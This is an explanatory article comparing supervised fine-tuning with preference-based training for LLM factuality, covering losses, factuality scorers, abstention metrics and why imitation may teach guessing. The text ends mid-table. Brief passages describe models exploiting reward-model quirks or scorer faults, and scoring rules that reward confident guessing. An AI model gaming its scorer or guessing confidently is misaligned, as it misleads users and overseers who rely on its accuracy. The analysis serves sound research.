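# Supervised fine-tuning as the baseline for preference-based training on factuality

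## The two kinds of training, and why one is measured against the other

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Such models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Developers can try to reduce hallucination with two broad kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model good answers to imitate. In preference-based training, they score or compare answers and train the model to favour the more accurate ones. Studies of preference-based training nearly always report a gain over a model that received only SFT, so interpreting the gain requires knowing which model was used for the comparison.

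### Pre-training and imitation

Both kinds of training start from a pre-trained model. During pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters over a very large body of text to make each token that came next more probable. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage, but it is still poor at answering questions. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may follow a question with several more questions, since real documents often continue that way.

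SFT continues the same next-token training on a much smaller collection $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ with target answers $y$. Writing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

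The second form expands the answer's log-probability into a sum over its tokens $y_t$, each predicted from the prompt and the target's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss would reach zero if the model gave every target probability 1. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's recorded actions without any reward signal. It shares that technique's weakness, which is that the model always continues the expert's text in training but has to continue its own in use. If it opens a biography with the wrong birthplace, it has already departed from the targets, and later errors can build on that one.

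The formula does not measure truth. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies with one hesitant guess at Paris is nearly always right, yet its loss is very high if the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, some of them absurd, gets a lower loss. Their example concerns pre-training, but the problem also applies to SFT because the loss is the same. Carefully chosen targets presumably reduce it.

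### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based training requires judgements about the quality of answers. The simplest kind is a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better ($y_w$) and the other as worse ($y_l$). In work on factuality, the better answer is usually the one with the larger share of true claims, as measured by an automatic factuality scorer.

To train on pairs one needs some account of how quality leads to a preference, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that

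$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. This fits factuality data a bit awkwardly, because in a study like that of Tian and colleagues the answer with the higher score is always labeled the winner, whether its lead is small or large.

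The classic way to use pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, and then train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward. Left unchecked, this second step tends to find answers that exploit quirks of the reward model. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

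$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the current model writes. It is zero when the current and reference models agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes disagreement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may collapse to a single high-scoring reply.

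Two algorithms are most often used to optimise this objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for robotics simulations and video games. PPO samples answers from the current model and raises or lowers the probability of each token according to how far the reward was above or below the prediction of a second network, the value function. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving further than that on one batch of samples brings no further gain.

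Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory needed to hold one. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. It keeps PPO's clipping but puts the drift penalty directly into the loss, whereas the usual PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward at each token.

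Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and then put that reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both answers share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's probability now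 to its probability under the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no separate reward model or fresh samples during training. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ up and that of the rejected response $y_l$ down, most strongly for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

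*DeepSeekMath* contains a formula that puts all these methods side by side. Each one changes the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

and the methods differ in where the answers $y$ come from and in the coefficient $c_t$. For SFT the answers come from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. For DPO they come from the SFT model, and the coefficient is positive for the better answer and negative for the worse. For PPO and GRPO they come from the model as it currently stands, with a coefficient that follows the reward and can have either sign. SFT, then, never pushes any text down directly. Goldberg describes the same asymmetry in the terms of learning theory: demonstrations carry only positive feedback, while a learner that offers its own answers can also find out that they are wrong.

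Published comparisons use "preference-based training" in both a strict and a wide sense. In the strict sense, it means training on pairs, as Tian and colleagues do with DPO. The wide sense also includes online reinforcement learning that uses a factuality score as the reward and never forms pairs, as in *TruthRL* (2025), where a verifier marks each answer as the model produces it. Goldberg uses a still broader definition, counting any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, whereas Jiang and colleagues reserve that name for the online kind.

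*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrains five published factuality methods that cover the whole range of preference-based training. FLAME uses DPO on pairs ranked by the share of supported claims. FactAlign uses KTO, a relative of DPO that takes single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH train on scores, using GRPO, a GRPO variant and PPO respectively. Because these methods train differently, a finding about one is at best weak evidence about the others.

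### One true answer and one false one

A small calculation shows which probability changes affect each loss. Suppose a prompt has a true answer A and a false answer B, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other outputs. We compare two cases in which training raises A to 0.6, but one leaves B at 0.3 and the other lowers it to 0.1. The SFT target is A, the preference pair is A over B, the reference model is the model before training, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

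| | A (true) | B (false) | Everything else | SFT loss on A | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A rises, B unchanged | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.684 |
| A rises, B cut | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.511 | 0.631 |

The SFT loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ at the start and $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$ after either change. The formula doesn't include B's probability, so the SFT loss is the same however the remaining probability is distributed. The DPO loss also starts at 0.693, because both ratios are 1 and $-\ln\sigma(0)=\ln 2$. The two losses start equal only because we set A at 0.5. In the first case, the argument of $\sigma$ rises to $0.1\times\ln(0.6/0.5)=0.018$ and the DPO loss drops to 0.684. In the second, the fall in B adds $0.1\times\ln(0.3/0.1)=0.110$ to the argument and the loss drops to 0.631, about seven times as far.

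In a real network the first case is optimistic, since A and B share parameters and an update that raises one will usually move the other. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small open model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a public set of human preference pairs. During training, the log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones. They attribute this to the loss, which moves the model towards the general domain, here dialogue, without penalizing the unwanted answers in it. The answers in those pairs differed in much more than facts. Two biographies that disagree only about a birth year are far more alike, so the supervised loss would probably separate them even less.

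The DPO loss can fall without any gain in accuracy. In both cases in the table, the probability of an answer other than A is 0.4, so if every other answer is false, the model is wrong 40% of the time in each. The loss can even fall while the true answer becomes less likely. If the probability of A drops to 0.4 and that of B to 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.650, lower than in the first case, although the SFT loss on A rises to 0.916.

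A reward on every sampled answer does cover the third column, but the result then depends on the scoring rule. If a true answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, both cases average 0.6. Amatya and colleagues report that KnowRL's correctness reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and +1 for an explicit non-attempt. If "everything else" is the model saying that it does not know, the first case averages 1.0 on that scale and the second averages 1.4.

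### Three roles for one supervised model

Researchers habitually measure preference training against SFT because of how RLHF pipelines work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce their "supervised learning baselines". They then used the supervised model as the starting point for PPO and as the reference model, penalising the new model at each token for departing from it. To evaluate the new model, they measured how often labellers preferred its outputs to those of the largest supervised model. Supervised models also produced most of the answers that labellers ranked for the preference data.

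When one model fills all three roles, it is the natural baseline because the preference-trained model and the SFT model then share their pre-training and supervised data. The difference between them is what the preference step added. A comparison with the raw pre-trained model would mix the effect of that step with the benefit of learning to answer questions. The baseline also takes little extra work to obtain. Jiang and colleagues note that developers usually run the two stages one after the other, so they already have the SFT model as a checkpoint.

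The subtraction measures only what the preference step added to this supervised model. It doesn't show whether preferences teach accuracy better than imitation does, because the preference stage also brings more training and more information, some of it from a scorer that the SFT stage never used. In InstructGPT, the supervised dataset had about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model's had 33,000 and PPO's another 31,000. An SFT model given the same prompts and the same scorer might have closed part of the gap.

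The name "SFT baseline" also covers models that share little beyond the loss function. InstructGPT's baseline learned from answers that people wrote. Tian and colleagues trained theirs on every answer they had sampled, including the inaccurate ones. Hong and colleagues started their DPO and PPO comparisons from SFT models trained on the preferred answer in each pair, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend building a reference model this way when the original SFT model is unavailable. The supervised method in *TruthRL* trains on ground-truth answers.

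Among the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, FLAME trains the model on its own generations for factual prompts and on human answers for other prompts, KnowRL starts with a supervised stage on worked reasoning, and FAITH uses the short gold answers from question-answering datasets. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares SFT methods with one another, rather than with preference training, by how well their targets match what the model already knows.

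These choices change what a reported gain means. A baseline trained on unfiltered samples has not been pushed towards the accurate ones. A baseline trained only on the preferred answer in each pair has already learned part of the preference signal, so DPO has less to add. According to an influential argument, a baseline trained on answers the model could not have known may have learned to guess. If so, preference training gets credit for fixing a problem that supervised fine-tuning caused. Even the InstructGPT baseline was not purely supervised, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT checkpoint by its reward model score.

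A single SFT model does not always fill all three roles. Hong and colleagues' ORPO adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the SFT loss, so it has no reference model and no separate supervised stage to start from. The iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current model at the start of each round, so after the first round its penalty no longer ties training to the SFT model. On their common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues start each method's preference stage from that method's own supervised model. However, they test for significance against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model from which all five methods began, so any gain or loss in that comparison reflects the supervised and preference stages together.

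## Choosing what to measure

A model can make fewer false statements by recalling facts better, writing less, or declining more questions. Common measures of factuality score these changes very differently, so two researchers using different measures can compare the same SFT baseline with the same preference-trained model and disagree about which is more factual.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

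A biography is rarely just true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method, which most later scorers follow in outline, begins with a language model that splits the answer into atomic claims, each a short sentence with one piece of information. A retriever then finds passages about each claim in a knowledge source $C$, such as Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether the passages support the claim. The score of an answer $y$ with claims $A_y$ is the supported share, and the score of the model is the average over its answers:

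$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],\qquad \text{FActScore}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(y_x)\mid \text{the model responds to } x\big].$$

Since only $C$ counts, a true claim that Wikipedia omits lowers the score. All claims weigh the same, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score no more than a wrong credit in a minor film. The average also leaves out prompts the model declined, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

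FActScore treats every piece of information as a claim. VeriScore (2024) keeps only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) gives as one reason why VeriScore suits subjects beyond biography. Take the invented sentence "Curie, the most inspiring scientist of her age, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911." FActScore would probably extract four claims (the two prizes, that she was a scientist, and that she was the most inspiring one of her age) and might find three of them supported. VeriScore should drop the claim that she was the most inspiring and find the other three supported.

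VeriScore checks claims with Google Search, and it also gives credit for how much the model tells the reader. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out the formulas. For an answer with $n$ claims, $S$ of them supported,

$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is factual precision, $R$ is a kind of recall, and $K$ is the number of correct claims expected from an answer in that domain. Amatya and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in an earlier pool of model answers, which was 20 for biographies and 19 for a set of fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact.

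The averaging method also affects reported precision. In the same comparison, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 27.6 claims per biography, of which VeriScore counted 12.0 as supported. That is 43% of all its claims, but its reported precision is 35% because VeriScore computes precision for each answer before averaging, so a short, inaccurate answer counts as much as a long, accurate one. An answer with no claims gets a precision of zero.

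### How far the scorers agree with people

To test FActScore, Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check biographies of 183 people written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of it for the three systems, respectively. According to the abstract, the automatic version has an error rate below 2%. This is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole model, so errors can cancel out when the scorer accepts a false claim and rejects a true one. No single version of the scorer stayed below 2% on all three systems.

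For someone comparing two models, the gap between them matters more than either score. The scores that Min and colleagues publish for two of their automatic versions show how much it can shrink:

| Who judged the claims | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3 | 71.5 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA with retrieval and a second check | 58.7 | 61.6 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 65.1 | 72.3 | 7.2 |

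The LLaMA version is almost perfect on ChatGPT but still misses most of the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI often copies search results, so its text is unusually different from ChatGPT's. A preference-trained model probably resembles its own SFT baseline more closely than PerplexityAI resembles ChatGPT, so the distortion should be smaller, though it may not disappear.

Amatya and colleagues give the best recent evidence on VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels, which matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.65. The two annotators agreed on only 78%, so part of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard to judge. Where they agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were correctly labelled, but only 65% of those it rejected were. If those rates held everywhere,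 a measured precision of 35% would mean that about 57% of the claims were supported ($0.35\times0.97+0.65\times0.35$), and a measured gap of 10 points between two models would be a real gap of about 6. This calculation assumes that VeriScore errs equally often on both models, which could be false if one of them states more obscure facts, because search is more likely to miss those.

Some of the errors arise when claims are extracted, before anyone checks them. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that 70.4% of the facts FActScore extracted were incomplete, against 43.4% for a rival extractor. FActScore doesn't rewrite claims so that they make sense on their own, which may explain much of the difference. However, GPT-4o did the judging, and the paper promotes a competing method. In *TriQua* (2026), two large models judged the quality of VeriScore's extracted claims, and their agreement, measured by kappa,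 ranged from 0.26 to 0.63. The low values may exaggerate the disagreement, since kappa can be small when nearly all the labels are the same. More worryingly, Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. *MedScore* (2025) also found that the verification method had large effects when checking medical answers. Web search snippets may be too short to settle a claim, so FaStFact, a newer scorer described in *ElementCheck* (2026), collects longer passages.

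VeriScore also gives full credit to supported claims that have nothing to do with the question, and to repeated claims. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are upper bounds, because the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed. If developers also train on such a scorer, the model may learn to exploit all these faults.

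### What precision leaves out

Suppose that the average answers of an SFT baseline and two preference-trained models contain the following numbers of claims. The figures are invented.

| | True | False | Precision | $F_1@19$ | $F_1@20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 14 | 12 | 53.8% | 0.622 | 0.609 |
| Model A | 10 | 3 | 76.9% | 0.625 | 0.606 |
| Model B | 15 | 4 | 78.9% | 0.789 | 0.769 |

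By precision, A and B look like near-equal successes. B is better than the baseline on both counts, so nobody who dislikes falsehoods could prefer the baseline. A avoids 9 false claims but loses 4 true ones. If a true claim is worth 1 and a false one costs $\lambda$, then A is the better model only when

$$10-3\lambda > 14-12\lambda,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda>\tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Almost everyone would set $\lambda$ far above that for advice on drug doses. It might well be lower for a first list of films to look up, since the reader will check each title anyway.

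The last two columns show that the ranking under $F_1@K$ depends on $K$. A beats the baseline at $K=19$ and loses to it at $K=20$, the two values that Amatya and colleagues used for their two datasets. When an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the formula reduces to $2S/(n+K)$, so a larger $K$ makes the extra false claims matter less. Choosing $K$ therefore implicitly sets $\lambda$, and few readers would notice.

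Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision, although GPT-4 stated 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. They also found that precision falls towards the end of an answer, partly because well-known facts such as nationality tend to come first. A model that just stopped earlier would gain precision without learning anything, so some comparison at matched length is useful. The model with the highest biography precision in Amatya and colleagues' benchmark averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer.

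Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. Readers who have the average numbers of true and false claims can apply whatever $\lambda$ suits their use.

### Short questions with three outcomes

Short factual questions are simpler to grade because each has a reference answer. SimpleQA consists of 4,326 such questions, and its official grading prompt has a language model mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PopQA includes a measure of how popular each question's subject is, so researchers can sample evenly across levels of popularity. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses 500 PopQA questions sampled this way.

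Three outcomes allow several different percentages. Here is another invented case with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Preference-trained | 36 | 24 | 40 | 36% | 24% | 60% |

Accuracy falls by 4 points, but the hallucination rate falls by 36 and accuracy on attempted questions rises by 20. For every 100 questions, the trained model gives 4 fewer right answers and 36 fewer wrong ones, so it is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good.

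The preference-trained model may not know anything new. If its replies to the other 60 questions match the baseline's, preference training taught it only which questions to decline. That is still a skill, because if it had declined 40 questions at random, it would on average have ended with 24 right and 36 wrong. The hallucination rate would have fallen from 60% to 36%, which looks like a large improvement, but accuracy on attempted questions would have stayed at 40%. Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead on its own, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. A report should therefore give at least two of the three percentages, and preferably the raw counts.

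Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. In Moon's experiment, 12.7% of the replies to one prompt declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the main grader, a language model, found another 7.7% that abstained less directly. A simple rule that looks for an opening phrase would miss those. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language-model grader matched the adjudicated labels 97.1% of the time, while a deterministic grader that used such a rule matched them 83.8% of the time. If preference training changes how a model phrases its doubts, the simpler grader could count the new phrasing as a change in honesty, or miss a real change.

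TruthfulQA is often reported alongside these benchmarks, but its 817 questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can fail them because it has read the wrong answer many times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) classes such failures as errors copied from the training data. It separately explains errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns and may have seen once or never. The paper also notes that post-training already reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model could therefore improve on TruthfulQA by learning to reject popular myths and still invent birthdays for obscure people as often as before.

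Models also behave differently on the two tests. Amatya and colleagues found that the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 81% of the SimpleQA questions they used but on only 11% of TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA grades are also not very reliable, because switching to a second judge model changed up to a third of the labels.

### Scoring rules and the incentive to guess

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues object that this rewards guessing. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gives partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose their models, data and algorithms.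 Kalai and colleagues argue that developers will therefore tend to keep the models that guess, and that a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the other benchmarks.

The proof concerns only what maximises the score. The claim that hallucination persists because developers rely on these scores is separate, and the evidence for it is mostly illustrative. For example, the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

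Their remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$, set $L/(1+L)=t$ and solve, which gives

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty for an error is 1 at $t=0.5$, 3 at $t=0.75$ and 9 at $t=0.9$. The 2025 preprint prints 2 for $t=0.75$, but the formula gives 3, as does the later version. Awarding $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentives.

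Applied to the 100 invented questions, the rule gives these totals:

| Confidence required ($t$) | Charge per error | SFT baseline | Preference-trained | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −20 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −140 | −36 | 0 |

The baseline wins only when $t$ is below 0.1, the threshold at which the penalty equals the 1/9 of a point found earlier. At $t=0.75$, the preference-trained model does much better than the baseline, but a model that never answered would beat both. The rule also applies to the long answers. If Model A's answer is the baseline's with 13 claims removed, then 4 of the removed claims (31%) were true. Removing them is right for a reader who wants more than 31% confidence in what they read, and $t=4/13$ gives the penalty of 4/9.

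Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the scoring rule, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere. They tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models, using a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With ordinary prompts, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with a penalty of 1 per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the questions. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

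Whether models follow a stated rule is much less certain. Moon tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At $t=0.75$, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Moon also fine-tuned one of the models on targets that followed the threshold. That model answered 17% of questions at $t=0.3$, which it had not seen in training, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5.

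Larger models seem to do somewhat better. The four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored lower at $t = 0.75$ and $0.9$ than a model that always abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to a threshold prompt written for GPT-4o, while 13 of 20 paraphrases produced abstention above 80% when the prompt demanded complete confidence. A difference between a baseline and a trained model under one wording may therefore come from the wording. It is safer to test several wordings and thresholds and check whether each model's abstention rises with $t$.

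A second difficulty is that someone has to choose $t$. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, which makes ordinary prompts the more realistic test. A grader can still apply the penalty without telling the model, but the ranking of two models may then depend on a threshold that neither was given. Reporting scores at several values of $t$ at least shows where the ranking changes.

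High thresholds also make it hard to tell models apart. On the scale where an abstention earns $t$, Moon calculated how much a perfect selector, which answers exactly the questions it would get right, could gain over always abstaining. The gain was 0.237 at $t=0.5$ and only 0.047 at $t=0.9$. At 0.75 and 0.9, grading two or three of the 500 replies per checkpoint differently would have erased the differences between the two ways of abstaining that Moon compared.

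Finally, the three categories are crude. They have no place for hedged answers such as "probably 1912, but check", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't account for how serious an error is. For open-ended prompts, they suggest counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Under that definition, typical answers from the SFT baseline, Model A and Model B would all count as errors, even though Model B makes a third as many false claims as the baseline.

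## What supervised targets teach a model about facts it does not know

Scoring rules give developers a reason to keep models that guess. Supervised fine-tuning may also teach guessing directly, when the target answers contain facts the model does not know. This is the main theoretical reason to expect preference-based training to beat SFT on factuality. Experiments since 2024 support part of the argument, but they also show that the guessing depends less on the supervised loss than on who chose the targets and what they knew about the model.

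### The argument from imitation

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk, summarised by The Decoder, that fine-tuning can encourage a model to fabricate even when the target answers are true. He pictures the pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns this graph into answers. If a training question asks for the genre of Star Wars and the target is "Sci-Fi", the fact is already in the graph, and the model learns to answer from the graph. If the question asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph doesn't contain the answer, "Solo", no function of the graph could produce that target. The example can then teach the model to offer a plausible title that the graph doesn't support.

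The opposite mistake is to write "I don't know" as the target for a fact the model has learned, which teaches it to withhold the fact. The right target therefore depends on the model, but the person writing it can't see which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the targets, and predicted that a small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more because ChatGPT's answers draw on more facts. Goldberg adds that the small model may copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions the small model could have answered.

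Goldberg limits his argument to questions the model must answer from memory, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When the model doesn't know the target answer, he says, it may simply memorise it, which is harmless but of little use because fine-tuning is meant to improve answers to other questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up.

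One can reach the same conclusion without the picture of a graph. Suppose the person who writes the targets looks up some fact $h$, such as a birthplace, and the model has only a belief $p(h\mid x)$ about it. If the model can't memorise the individual answers, the supervised loss is lowest when

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_h p(h\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,h),$$

where $p(y\mid x,h)$ describes how the writer words an answer after looking up $h$. Sampling from this mixture is the same as drawing a birthplace at random from the model's beliefs and then writing as if one had just looked it up. Say the model's beliefs are well calibrated and give 40% to Lyon, 35% to Paris and 25% to Marseille. It will name the three cities at those rates, always in the writer's confident tone, and will be right only $0.4^2+0.35^2+0.25^2=34.5\%$ of the time. It never hedges, because the writer never had to. If the model knows more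 than the writer, imitation instead makes it reproduce the writer's ignorance. The training loss gives no warning in either case.

Schulman and Goldberg both propose reinforcement learning as the remedy. When the model writes its own answers, made-up ones usually score badly, so in the long run it does better to rely on what it knows or to abstain. But training can only reinforce abstention if the model sometimes abstains, so Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised "I don't know" targets. Schulman similarly would use imitation to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

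The exact solution of the penalised objective, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, depends strongly on the reference model. Suppose the reference model outputs "I don't know" with probability 0.001, and the reward for this response is higher by 1 than for any other. The optimal model then abstains 96% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 0.7% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5. Even with the smaller $\beta$, the model would initially abstain in only about one sample per thousand, so training might take a long time to make abstention more common.

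One reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that fine-tuning usually updates the whole network, so training on "Solo" might teach the model the fact. Another objected that InstructGPT's supervised models hallucinated less than its RLHF models. That comparison can't settle the question, because InstructGPT's supervised targets did not vary in how well they matched the model's knowledge. Several later experiments do vary this.

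### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, began by measuring what a model knew. They took short questions based on Wikidata, a database of facts, and put each one to the base model PaLM 2-S under ten prompts, each containing four random worked examples. For every prompt they collected the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 random samples. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to place each fact in one of four grades:

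| Grade | Condition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but some samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

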